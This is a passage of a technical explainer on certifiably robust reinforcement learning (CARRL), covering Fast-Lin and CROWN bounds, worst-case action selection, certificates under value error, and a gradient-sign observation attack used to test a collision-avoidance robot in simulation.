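$$\underline{Q}(o,a)=v^{(0)}o+c-\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\bigl|v^{(0)}_i\bigr| .$$

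The agent subtracts the sum to account for its uncertainty about the state. An input with a radius of zero adds nothing to it. The original Fast-Lin uses one radius $\varepsilon$ for all inputs and subtracts $\varepsilon\sum_i|v^{(0)}_i|$. Lütjens and colleagues adapted this for robots by moving the radius inside the sum, so that each input can have its own radius.

The same argument works for other shapes. If the set contains the states whose errors, each divided by its own radius, have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most 1, the formula becomes

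$$\underline{Q}(o,a)=v^{(0)}o+c-\bigl\|\varepsilon\odot v^{(0)}\bigr\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The $\ell_q$ norm is the *dual norm* of $\ell_p$: it gives the largest value that a linear function with given coefficients can reach on the unit ball of the $\ell_p$ norm. For a box, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, which gives the sum above.

For example, with coefficients 3 and −4 and radii 0.1 and 0.2, the products are 0.3 and −0.8. The agent subtracts 1.1 for a box, about 0.85 for an ellipse and 0.8 for a diamond. The amount is largest for the box because only the box allows both errors to reach their maximum together. For ellipses and diamonds, Everett and colleagues still compute the initial ranges from the surrounding box, and they note that this can classify too many units as undecided. The bound is still valid but looser than necessary.

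### The certified rule as an algorithm

Given an observation $o$, the radii $\varepsilon$ and the trained weights, the agent does the following at each step:

1. Compute the exact range of every unit in the first hidden layer.
2. Classify those units as active, inactive or undecided, and set their slopes.
3. For each later hidden layer in turn, bound every unit's input with the backward product and the closed form, then classify the units and set their slopes.
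4. For each action, run the backward product from the output to the input and compute $\underline{Q}(o,a)$.
5. Take the action with the highest $\underline{Q}(o,a)$.

Computing the bounds requires no search or iterative solver. The slopes depend on the observation and the radii, so the agent has to redo the calculation when either changes, but the weights stay fixed. If each unit is either active throughout the set or inactive throughout it, the network is linear over the set and the bounds are exact. The agent can check this without extra computation, and when it holds, the agent's action is the one the worst-case rule would have chosen.

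### An example where the loose bound changes the action

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the rule can go wrong. Let the observation be 0.5 and the radius 1, so the state lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and let the Q-values be

$$Q(s,a_1)=\text{ReLU}(s)+\text{ReLU}(1-s),\qquad Q(s,a_2)=0.85 .$$

For states between 0 and 1, the two terms of the first Q-value add up to 1. Outside that range, one term is zero and the other exceeds 1. The exact minimum for $a_1$ is therefore 1, and $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ in every possible state. Both the nominal policy and the worst-case rule choose $a_1$.

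Interval propagation gives $a_1$ a lower bound of 0. Each unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so each output can be zero, and the method adds the two zeros. But no state makes both outputs zero, because that would require $s\le 0$ and $s\ge 1$.

For Fast-Lin, both units are undecided with slope 0.75. Both have a positive weight, so each gets its lower line:

$$Q(s,a_1)\ \ge\ 0.75\,s+0.75\,(1-s)=0.75 .$$

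The state cancels out, so here Fast-Lin fully preserves the dependence that interval propagation loses. But the slopes are below 1, and the bound is 0.75 instead of 1. The bound for $a_2$ is exactly 0.85. An agent using Fast-Lin therefore takes $a_2$ and loses between 0.15 and 0.65 in Q-value, depending on the state. Its certificate would give the larger figure.

We can also find the radius at which this starts. Up to a radius of 0.5 both units are active and the bound is exact. For a larger radius $\rho$, each unit's range runs from $0.5-\rho$ to $0.5+\rho$, so its slope, and with it the bound, is

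$$\frac{0.5+\rho}{2\rho}=0.5+\frac{0.25}{\rho}.$$

This falls below 0.85 when $\rho$ exceeds $0.25/0.35\approx 0.71$. Interval propagation gives a bound of $1-2\rho$ for $\rho<0.5$, so the switch comes at $\rho=0.075$.

| Radius | Exact minimum for $a_1$ | Interval propagation | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
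| 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

The last column shows CROWN, a generalisation of Fast-Lin introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). CROWN allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the lower slope can take any value in that range. The usual adaptive rule sets it to 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and to 0 otherwise. In the example, both lower slopes become 1 and the bound is $s+(1-s)=1$, which is exact, so the agent keeps $a_1$ at every radius.

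The drawback of this freedom is that lower and upper bounds no longer share a backward product. CROWN also works for activation functions smoother than the ReLU, such as tanh and the sigmoid. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues obtained certified radii up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin.

However, Fast-Lin's bound can be tighter than CROWN's. If the observation moves to −0.25 and the radius stays at 1, the state lies between −1.25 and 0.75. The second unit is now active. The first has $u=0.75$ and $l=-1.25$, so the adaptive rule gives it a lower slope of 0. The bound becomes $1-s$, whose minimum is 0.25. Fast-Lin uses a slope of 0.375 and gets about 0.53, while the exact minimum is still 1. The adaptive rule sets the slope for each unit separately, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Some later methods therefore search for the slopes that give the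 highest bound. Here too, a slope of 1 would have given the exact answer.

Even interval propagation sometimes gives a tighter lower bound than Fast-Lin. If the Q-value is $\text{ReLU}(s)$ and $s$ lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives the exact minimum of 0, while Fast-Lin gives −0.5. The larger of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so an agent can compute both and keep the larger.

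### Splitting the uncertainty set

Another remedy is to divide the set into pieces, bound the Q-value on each piece and take the lowest result. Smaller pieces have narrower ranges and fewer undecided units. In the first example, halving the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 doesn't help, because Fast-Lin still gives 0.75 on each half. Cutting it into four equal pieces makes the bound exact, because the cuts fall at 0, 0.5 and 1 and no unit is undecided on any piece.

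Everett describes a greedy method for choosing where to split the set. It first evaluates the network at random states in the set, then repeatedly splits the piece whose bounds lie furthest outside the range of the sampled outputs. The guarantee still comes from the bounds, because the samples only determine which piece to split. In a simulated encounter between two agents, the robot reached its goal in 7 seconds with this method instead of 9, and still avoided the other agent. Everett attributes the difference to tighter estimates of the worst-case Q-values, but the result comes from a single illustrative run.

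The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs. Halving the range of each of two inputs gives 4 pieces, while doing the same for 20 inputs gives about a million. The method is therefore much better suited to the pedestrian task, where only two inputs are uncertain, than to images.

### Exact, linear-programming and greedy bounds

Linear programming is a third option, between the exact minimum and Fast-Lin. For each undecided unit, it keeps both lower limits, $x\ge 0$ and $x\ge z$, together with the upper line. These constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over the range. A solver minimises the Q-value subject to all the constraints at once. Fast-Lin is a *greedy* version of this, because it fixes one lower and one upper line per unit before computing their effect on the final bound.

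Writing $Q_{\text{LP}}$ for the linear program's result, Everett and colleagues give the ordering

$$Q(o,a)\ \ge\ \min_{s\in\mathcal{U}(o)}Q(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{LP}}(o,a)\ \ge\ \underline{Q}(o,a).$$

The last step assumes that both methods start from the same ranges for the hidden units. In the example with observation 0.5 and radius 1, the four values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, so the whole loss comes from the greedy choice of lines, not the linear program.

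The experiments by Weng and colleagues give some idea of the gaps in practice. On small networks, the certified radius differed by a factor of two to three from the exact one found with Reluplex, and Fast-Lin was over 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, the comparison was with methods based on linear programming, and it gave a 10% gap and a 33- to 14,000-fold speed-up. Lütjens and colleagues attribute these last figures to a comparison with exact methods, which makes the bounds sound tighter than they are. All these figures come from certifying how large a perturbation an image classifier can withstand, so they don't show how far a Q-value bound falls below the true minimum.

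The more relevant test for CARRL is whether better bounds would change the robot's actions. Everett and colleagues ran the collision-avoidance task with the full linear program in place of Fast-Lin. Over 60 episodes, the two versions chose the same action on more than 99% of steps when the assumed radius was below 0.1 m. At larger radii they diverged, as Fast-Lin's greedy bounds became too conservative.

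The rewards were similar throughout. Fast-Lin did slightly better when the assumed radius was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large. This makes sense if loose bounds act much like a somewhat larger radius, which helps an agent that is not cautious enough and hurts one that is too cautious.

The two versions agreed on 99% of steps, but they may still have differed at least once in many runs. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a different action, about 40% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. The similar rewards suggest that most of these differences did little harm.

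The rule uses only the ranking of the bounds, so if every action's bound were too low by the same amount, the robot would act as it would with exact minima. More generally, Everett and colleagues point out that the choice is the same whenever the certified bound is a strictly monotonic function of the exact minimum, though the function has to be increasing, or the ranking would be reversed. The example above fails this condition because one action's bound is loose and the other's is exact. In the robot's network all 11 actions share the same hidden units, so their bounds may tend to loosen together, although nothing guarantees this.

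The comparison tests only the greedy step. Both versions rely on a relaxation, and the exact rule might lead to a different action from either. A plot of sampled Q-values gives a rough idea of the total error for one position of the pedestrian. With a small radius, the bounds lie close to the lowest sampled values. With the largest radius shown, the lowest sampled Q-value for turning fully right is 0.3, while the certified bound is 0.16. Since sampling can only overestimate the minimum, the gap between the bound and the true minimum is at most 0.14, but that is still large in a task where the best possible return is 1.

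### Run times

Lütjens and colleagues reported that each decision took about 20 ms. A plain pass through their network took about 1 ms and a pass with bounds about 2 ms, but their code ran the pass with bounds separately for each of the 11 actions. The robot moves 2 cm in 20 ms at 1 m/s, so even this version was fast enough for the task.

The later code computes the bounds for all actions in parallel. Everett and colleagues measured it on a single desktop processor, an Intel i7-6700K.

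| Task | Hidden layers | Actions | Plain pass | Pass with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 2 layers of 4 units | 2 | 0.24 ± 0.03 ms | 0.68 ± 0.06 ms |
| Collision avoidance | 2 layers of 64 units | 11 | 0.30 ± 0.04 ms | 1.85 ± 1.62 ms |

Computing the bounds thus makes each decision about three times slower in cartpole and six times slower in collision avoidance. The plain pass also became faster between the two papers, from about 1 ms to 0.30 ms for a network of the same size, so parallel computation does not explain the whole improvement.

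In collision avoidance, the spread in decision times is nearly as large as the mean, so some decisions probably took several milliseconds. The slowest decision matters more than the average for a controller with a fixed deadline, and the paper does not report it. The two networks are also too small to show how the method scales. The cartpole network has eight hidden units, and most of its 0.24 ms is probably software overhead.

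Both CARRL papers cite Weng and colleagues for the claim that Fast-Lin's run time grows linearly with network size, but counting operations suggests steeper growth for wide networks. With $m$ layers of $n$ units, a plain pass takes roughly $mn^2$ multiplications. To find the ranges of all hidden units, the agent must carry $n$ rows back from each layer through all the layers before it, which takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ multiplications. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work of a plain pass by four and the work of computing the bounds by about eight. Parallel hardware can keep much of this extra work from adding to the run time, up to a point.

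### Larger networks and newer verifiers

In 2018, Weng and colleagues could certify image classifiers with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core, and Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute for a network of that size with CROWN. These times are for finding the largest certifiable radius, which requires computing the bounds repeatedly, whereas CARRL needs them for only one radius. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Everett and colleagues put Fast-Lin's time at under 200 ms per image. At that speed, an agent could make about five decisions a second, which is too few for many robots.

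Newer tools build on the same relaxations. Auto_LiRPA is a software library that computes linear bounds for many network architectures. The verifier α,β-CROWN also optimises the slopes of the lower lines and, when a plain relaxation is inconclusive, splits the problem into cases. Exhaustive splitting can settle a question exactly, but the time it takes grows exponentially in the worst case.

Marzari and colleagues compare such tools on reinforcement learning policies with sensor noise, including policies for cartpole, a lunar lander and an aircraft that must rejoin a formation. Like CARRL's, all the policies are fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions. Many of the tools performed similarly on a standard aircraft collision avoidance test. On the other policies, tools based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of cases grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl,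 a similar tool, scaled well.

This supports CARRL's choice of relaxation over exact solving, but it does not show how large a network a robot could use. The comparison plots total time against the number of properties checked, which suits offline testing of a finished policy. Choosing a network size for a robot requires knowing how long the slowest single decision takes.

These verifiers also do more than the certified rule requires, because the rule works with any valid lower bound. An agent could therefore start with a quick relaxation, spend the remaining time splitting cases for the leading actions, and use the best bounds it has found by its deadline. Everett and colleagues designed CARRL so that a better bounding method could replace Fast-Lin without other changes, and they describe switching to CROWN as a minor change.

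## What the certificate proves and what it assumes

Everett and colleagues prove that when one action may turn out badly and another is better throughout the uncertainty set, the worst-case rule avoids the first. They also prove that the certified rule makes the same choice as the worst-case rule if its bounds rank the actions correctly, and that the agent's loss from not knowing the true state is at most a number it can compute. For these proofs, they set the assumed radius equal to the attack radius, so that the true state lies in the set. A larger assumed radius would also ensure this.

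### Avoiding a bad action

Suppose action $a'$ has a Q-value of at most $q$ in at least one state in the set, while action $a''$ has a Q-value above $q$ in every state in the set. Then the lowest value of $a'$ is at most $q$ and the lowest value of $a''$ is above $q$. The worst-case rule takes the action with the highest minimum, so it does not take $a'$.

For the robot, $q$ might be 0, because a negative Q-value means a collision is likely. If going straight has a negative value for one possible position of the pedestrian and bearing right has a positive value for all of them, the robot will not go straight, though it might under the nominal policy. But if every heading has a negative value for at least one possible position, no action qualifies as $a''$, so the claim gives no guarantee.

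The claim holds for exact minima, but the certified rule can violate it. In the ReLU example with a radius of 1, $a_1$ is worth at least 1 in every state and $a_2$ is worth 0.85. With $q=0.9$, the worst-case rule avoids $a_2$, but the certified rule takes it because Fast-Lin's lower bound for $a_1$ is only 0.75. The certified rule needs the stronger condition $\underline{Q}(o,a'')>q$. The certified bound of $a'$ is at most its exact minimum, which is at most $q$, so $a''$ has the higher bound.

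### Matching the worst-case rule

As before, $Q_L(o,a)$ is the exact minimum. If $\underline{Q}(o,a)=g(Q_L(o,a))$ for all actions, where $g$ is strictly increasing, then the certified bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima, and the two rules agree. The function $g$ may differ between observations, because the agent compares actions only within a single decision.

A decreasing function from exact minima to certified bounds would not preserve the ranking of the actions. For example, the strictly decreasing function $g(x)=1-x/2$ maps exact minima of 1 and 2 to certified bounds of 0.5 and 0. Both bounds are valid, but the certified rule takes the action with the lower minimum. The function must also be the same for all actions, and the ReLU example does not meet this condition.

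The agent does not need a perfect ranking of the actions. Let $\eta$ be the exact minimum of the worst-case rule's action minus that action's certified bound. No action's certified bound exceeds its exact minimum, so the two rules agree whenever the best exact minimum exceeds the second best by more than $\eta$. The example does not meet this condition, because the lead is 0.15 and $\eta$ is 0.25. If the rules disagree, the certified rule's action still has a certified bound at least as high as that of the worst-case rule's action, so its exact minimum is at most $\eta$ below the best one.

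The agent can sometimes confirm that the rules agree, even though it has no access to $\eta$. An action's Q-value at any state in the set is at least as high as its exact minimum over the set. So if the chosen action's certified bound is at least as high as one such Q-value for every other action, no other action can have a higher minimum. Computing each Q-value takes one ordinary forward pass through the network.

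### The certificate

Write $\overline{Q}(o,a)$ for the certified upper bound, which the agent computes in the same way as the lower one, and $a_c$ for the action it takes. The certificate is

$$C(o)=\max_a\overline{Q}(o,a)-\underline{Q}(o,a_c),$$

and for the true state $s$ it guarantees that

$$0\ \le\ \max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_c)\ \le\ C(o).$$

The left inequality holds because $a_c$ is one of the actions in the maximum. For the right inequality, $s$ lies in the uncertainty set, so the bounds hold at $s$. The best action in $s$ is worth no more than its own upper bound, and therefore no more than the highest upper bound. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound. Subtracting this lower bound from the highest upper bound gives the right inequality.

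The agent can therefore limit its loss without knowing the true state or which action is best there. The certificate bounds this loss relative to an agent that knows the true state, so more computing time alone cannot always reduce it to zero. For this reason, Everett and colleagues call CARRL "certifiably robust" and don't claim that it finds the correct action for the true state.

In the ReLU example, the highest upper bound is 1.5, for $a_1$. The chosen action, $a_2$, has a lower bound of 0.85. The certificate is the difference, 0.65, which equals the largest possible loss.

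### A tighter form

The certificate is usually larger than the greatest possible loss. Let $Q(s,a_1)=s+1$ and $Q(s,a_2)=s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The agent takes $a_1$, which is better by 1 in every state, and loses nothing. But the highest upper bound is 2 and the lower bound of $a_1$ is 1, so the certificate is 1. Both bounds are exact, but $a_1$ reaches them in different states, the upper bound at $s=1$ and the lower bound at $s=0$.

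The certificate can never be smaller than the range of the chosen action, $\overline{Q}(o,a_c)-\underline{Q}(o,a_c)$. This matters for collision avoidance because part of each action's range is a change that the actions share and that has little effect on which is better. In the positions that Everett and colleagues plot, a nearer pedestrian lowers the values of both headings shown, fully right and straight ahead.

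To remove the shared part, the agent can bound the difference between two actions directly. Let $\overline{\Delta}(o,a)$ be a certified upper bound on $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_c)$ over the set. Then

$$C_{\text{dir}}(o)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{a\ne a_c}\overline{\Delta}(o,a)\Bigr)$$

also limits the loss. In the linear example the difference is $-1$ in every state, so $C_{\text{dir}}=0$.

To calculate the direct certificate, the agent starts the backward product with a row vector that has 1 for $a$ and $-1$ for $a_c$, and reuses the ranges it has already found for the hidden units. The robot needs ten more backward products per decision. Everett uses the same differences to verify a classifier, with one for each competing label. The predicted label is safe if no competitor can overtake it anywhere in the set. With Fast-Lin, the direct certificate is never larger than the original one, because the slopes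 are the same for every action and terms that two actions share cancel.

| Example | Action taken | Original certificate | Direct certificate | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, Fast-Lin | $a_2$ | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ReLU, CROWN | $a_1$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The direct form could also have corrected the choice in the second row. If the agent had computed it for $a_1$, it would have got $0.85-0.75=0.10$, against 0.65 for $a_2$. Choosing the action with the smallest value amounts to a certified version of minimax regret. This requires all 110 comparisons for the robot, and the choice can depend on irrelevant actions.

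### When the Q-values are wrong

The certificate concerns the network's own value estimates (Q-values). Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that CARRL essentially guarantees only this estimate at each step, not the reward the agent will receive. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that training will not remove the error in these estimates.

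They suggest a simple correction. Suppose the value error is at most $\alpha$ for every state and action. Then $Q^*$ lies between $\underline{Q}-\alpha$ and $\overline{Q}+\alpha$, and the certificate grows by $\alpha$ at each end:

$$\max_a Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a_c)\ \le\ C(o)+2\alpha.$$

The agent's choice stays the same, because subtracting $\alpha$ from every lower bound does not change their order.

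The choice can still be wrong. If two actions have exact worst cases of 0.50 and 0.45 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, their true worst cases could be 0.40 and 0.55. The agent keeps the first action only because a single $\alpha$ does not show which value is too high. If the designer had a separate limit for each action, say 0.30 for the first because it was rare in training and 0.05 for the second, the lower bounds on $Q^*$ would be 0.20 and 0.40, and the agent should switch.

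The certified rule also needs a more accurate value function than the nominal policy does. In this invented example, the network overestimates the value of both actions by 0.3 in state 2.

| | $Q^*$, state 1 | $Q^*$, state 2 | $Q$, state 1 | $Q$, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Action B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The network ranks the actions correctly in each state, so the nominal policy makes no mistakes when its observations are accurate. The worst-case rule would pick B, whose minimum is 0.4, if it used $Q^*$, but it picks A when it uses the network's values. A designer who tests only how well the network acts on accurate observations would miss this error.

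How the error is spread over the states also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, construct a decision problem in which $Q$ can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ on average and the nominal policy errs in only a tiny share of states. Yet almost every state has a neighbour within the attack radius where the policy picks a worse action, because the errors form narrow, closely spaced spikes. If the largest error is small, only a small share of the states in the same problem is vulnerable.

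The certified rule protects against some value errors but spreads the effect of others. A spike that overestimates a bad action can make the nominal policy choose it, but it does not raise the action's minimum over a set that also contains points where the action's value is low. A spike that underestimates a good action affects the nominal policy only if the reading falls on the spike. Under the certified rule, it lowers the action's bound for every reading within the assumed radius of the spike, because the set around each of those readings contains it.

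### Can anyone bound the value error?

Nobody can measure the value error directly, because $Q^*$ is unknown. One can work with the *Bellman error* instead, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation for $Q^*$ when one puts $Q$ into it. Write $\mathcal{T}Q$ for the right-hand side. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ to two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, and $\mathcal{T}Q^*=Q^*$. With $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute value over all states and actions, it follows that

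$$\|Q-Q^*\|\ \le\ \|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|+\gamma\,\|Q-Q^*\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|Q-Q^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.97$, a Bellman error of at most 0.01 everywhere gives $\alpha\approx0.33$. That would add 0.67 to the certificate in a task where the best possible return is 1. It is also hard to establish that the error is this small everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider the largest Bellman error intractable to compute exactly, because the environment is unknown and the states are continuous.

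Results from training on a substitute for the largest Bellman error suggest that the largest error matters in practice too. In the Atari game BankHeist, an agent trained on the average Bellman error scored 1,326 without an attack and 27 under one. An agent trained on the substitute scored about 1,356 in both cases. But the substitute also fits the network's values at perturbed states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the largest error instead of the average.

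Theoretical work on the learning process gives several kinds of bounds. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) bounds the value error at each step of a finite run by a weighted sum of the Bellman errors at that step and later ones. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) bounds the expected gap between $Q^*$ and the learned policy's value. This bound depends on the amount of data, how well the optimiser solves each training step, and what the network can represent. A bound on an average cannot serve as $\alpha$, because the uncertainty set may lie where the error is large.

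*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the largest error. One term in the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Another is the error that would remain with the best possible weights. Training may not find those weights, and nobody can calculate that error without $Q^*$. Such results help explain when learning should work, but none gives a number that a designer could add to the certificate of a particular trained network.

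A simulator allows a partial check of the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$. The true value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. If the designer takes $a$ in $s$ many times and follows some good policy afterwards, the average return is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on $Q^*(s,a)$. An average above $Q(s,a)$ therefore shows that the network underestimates the action, but an average below it is inconclusive, because a better policy might have achieved a higher return. The check can find underestimates, which tend to make the agent too cautious, but it cannot confirm overestimates, which could lead the agent into a collision.

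### When the errors continue

Even if $Q=Q^*$, an action's certified lower bound would not be a lower bound on the return under attack, because $Q^*$ assumes correct observations from the next step on, and an attacker can keep falsifying them.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, give a small example. The state starts at 1, and the agent's action is the number it observes. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus noise that averages zero. Over two steps with correct observations, the expected reward is $2+4=6$. Suppose each observation can be wrong by up to 0.5. If the first reading is 0.5 and the second is correct, the expected rewards are 1.5 and 3, for a total of 4.5. If the second reading is also too low by 0.5, the total falls to 4. A bound that assumed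 correct observations after the first step would be 4.5, but an attacker can push the expected reward down to 4.

CAROL, Yang and colleagues' method, gets the correct figure of 4 by carrying the whole range of possible states from one step to the next. This requires a model of the environment, which CAROL learns. A designer can measure the model's error, unlike the value error, by comparing predicted next states with the ones that occur. The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. If the model's error exceeds its stated limit with probability $\delta$ at each step, the certified reward over $T$ steps falls by a constant times $1-(1-\delta)^T$. For $\delta=1\%$ and 50 steps, that factor is 0.39.

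The value under continuing attack has an equation of its own. For a fixed policy $\pi$ that always takes the same action on the same observation, the general form proved by Zhang and colleagues reduces to

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{o\in B(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,\pi(o))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\tilde V(s')\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $B(s)$ contains the observations that the attacker can produce in state $s$. The same $\tilde V$ stands on both sides, so the attack continues at every later step. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the correct value. CARRL's policy is fixed once the designer has fixed the weights and the radius, so in principle one could evaluate it in this way. In practice one would need the environment's transition probabilities and a search over observations in every state.

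*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls the difference between a policy's ordinary value and $\tilde V$ the robustness gap. Zhang and colleagues bound this gap by a constant times the largest change an attack can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is about 2,160 for $\gamma=0.97$ and rewards of at most 1. CARRL picks a single action, so the change in probabilities is either 0 or 1, and the bound is useless if even one perturbation in one state can change the action.

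The assumption about future observations is harmless if no perturbation within the radius ever changes the optimal action. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that $Q^*$ is then also the optimal value under continuing attack. They argue that exceptions are rare, because they occur only near ties between actions or jumps in $Q^*$. This is plausible for Atari games in which an attacker can change each pixel by one grey level out of 255, but much less plausible for a robot whose headings are six degrees apart and whose measurement of a nearby pedestrian's position may be wrong by tens of centimetres.

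The single-step certificates together give a guarantee for the whole run, but a weak one. Suppose that $Q=Q^*$ and no certificate exceeds $c$, and let $L(s)$ be the expected loss from state $s$ onwards, compared with an optimal agent that always sees the true state. The current action adds at most $c$ to this loss, and the rest of the run adds the discounted loss from the next state, so $L(s)\le c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')]$. Applying this repeatedly gives $L(s)\le c(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=c/(1-\gamma)$, even if the attack never stops, because every step has its own certificate. With $\gamma=0.97$ the bound is about $33c$. Returns in the pedestrian task lie between −0.25 and 1, so the loss can never exceed 1.25, and the bound rules nothing out once $c$ reaches 0.0375. In the plotted example, turning fully right has a gap of 0.14, which exceeds this threshold, and the original certificate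 would be at least as large as that gap if the robot took that action.

The direct certificate can replace $C$ in this argument and may give a more useful total. A value error of at most $\alpha$ raises the limit to $(c+2\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$. If the observations are perfect, $c$ can be 0 and the limit becomes $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, a standard result that *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes from Kearns and Singh.

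Part of the weakness comes from counting every step at the highest rate. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is moving away. Adding up the discounted certificates of the steps actually taken would often give a smaller total. But the agent learns each certificate only when it reaches that step, so the total would be available only after the run.

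### An attacker who knows the rule

Kumar and colleagues criticise earlier certificates for assuming an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. CARRL's bound for a single step does not depend on that assumption. It covers every state in the set, so it holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the assumed radius and the rule.

The attacker can search the errors open to him for the reading that makes the certified rule lose most. Over several steps, he can also steer the robot towards places where every heading has a poor worst case. Each loss stays within its certificate, but the later certificates can be large.

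The attacker may also be able to choose when to attack. Kumar and colleagues limit his total effort $B$, the square root of the summed squares of the errors he introduces over the whole run. If he spreads this effort evenly over 50 steps, the error at each step is about $0.14B$. An assumed radius of $0.14B$ would cover that attack, but not one that uses all of $B$ on the step just before a collision. To cover both, the agent would have to assume a radius of $B$ at every step.

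### When the assumed radius is too small

If the true state lies outside the set, the first two claims don't apply to the robot's actual situation. The certificate's proof then fails, because the best action may be worth more than its upper bound and the chosen action may be worth less than its lower bound.

In the earlier example, the pedestrian is 30 cm from her measured position, so going straight is worth 0.15 instead of the apparent 0.70, while bearing right is worth 0.60. If the robot allows for only 10 cm of error, it calculates that going straight is worth between 0.65 and 0.75. It then goes straight with a certificate of 0.10 and gets 0.45 less than it would have by bearing right, and it can't detect the mistake from anything it computes.

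If the designer knew how fast Q-values can change, the guarantee would weaken gradually as the true state moved away from the set. Suppose no action's value changes by more than $K$ per centimetre. Then the loss is at most $C(o)+2Kd$ when the true state is $d$ centimetres outside the set. In the example, the value of going straight falls by at least 0.50 over 20 cm, so $K$ is at least 0.025 and the bound is at least 1.10, which is valid but of little use.

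A designer can do better by using one radius to choose the action and another to compute the certificate, because the proof of the certificate works for any action, however the agent chose it. The robot could choose its heading with a radius of 10 cm, to avoid excessive caution, and then compute the certificate for that heading with a radius of 30 cm. This second certificate would be at least $0.70-0.15=0.55$, a clear sign that the heading depends on the reading being accurate.

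## Collision avoidance in simulation

Both CARRL papers test whether the robot hits fewer people in the pedestrian task, because a valid bound on Q-values does not by itself show this. The simulator they use computes how the agents move but not the forces on them.

### The simulator and the network

The simulation has one robot and one pedestrian. As before, the robot chooses among 11 heading changes, moves at a constant 1 m/s, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. The network's inputs are the robot's goal, both agents' radii, and the pedestrian's position and velocity. Attacks and noise change only the pedestrian's position, which is the only input with an assumed perturbation radius above zero.

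Everett and colleagues trained a DQN with two hidden layers of 64 units for 400,000 steps on accurate observations. The share of random actions fell from 50% to 5% during training. The other agent could stand still, move straight to its goal, or follow one of two policies that avoid collisions. These were ORCA, an algorithm in which each agent does half of the avoiding, and GA3C-CADRL, a learned policy from the same group.

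In the main tests of the 2021 paper, the pedestrian walks to her goal at constant velocity and never makes way for the robot. The network cannot distinguish her from a pedestrian who is about to step aside based on a single reading, because both may have the same position and velocity. Its Q-values therefore reflect a mixture of the behaviours in training and are probably a little too high for this pedestrian. Keeping extra distance could help the robot even when its measurements are perfect.

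Each result is an average over 500 runs, 100 with each of five random seeds. The seeds set only the agents' starting positions, goals and radii. Lütjens and colleagues used the same five seeds for every setting, which makes the settings easier to compare. But each paper describes a single trained network, and training again can produce a noticeably different value function, so the results do not show how much the useful range of radii would vary between networks.

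### The gradient-sign attack

The attacker in these tests knows the network and the true state. He uses a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which changes the observation in five steps:

1. Compute the Q-values in the true state $s$ and find the action $w$ with the lowest one.
2. Turn the Q-values into probabilities $p_a$ with the softmax function.
3. Take the loss $\mathcal{L}=-\log p_w$, which is small when the network rates $w$ highly.
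4. Compute how the loss changes with each coordinate of the pedestrian's position.
5. Shift each coordinate by the full attack radius $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ in the direction that lowers the loss.

The robot then receives the observation

$$o=s-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}\odot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s\mathcal{L}\bigr),\qquad \nabla_s\mathcal{L}=\sum_a p_a\nabla_sQ(s,a)-\nabla_sQ(s,w).$$

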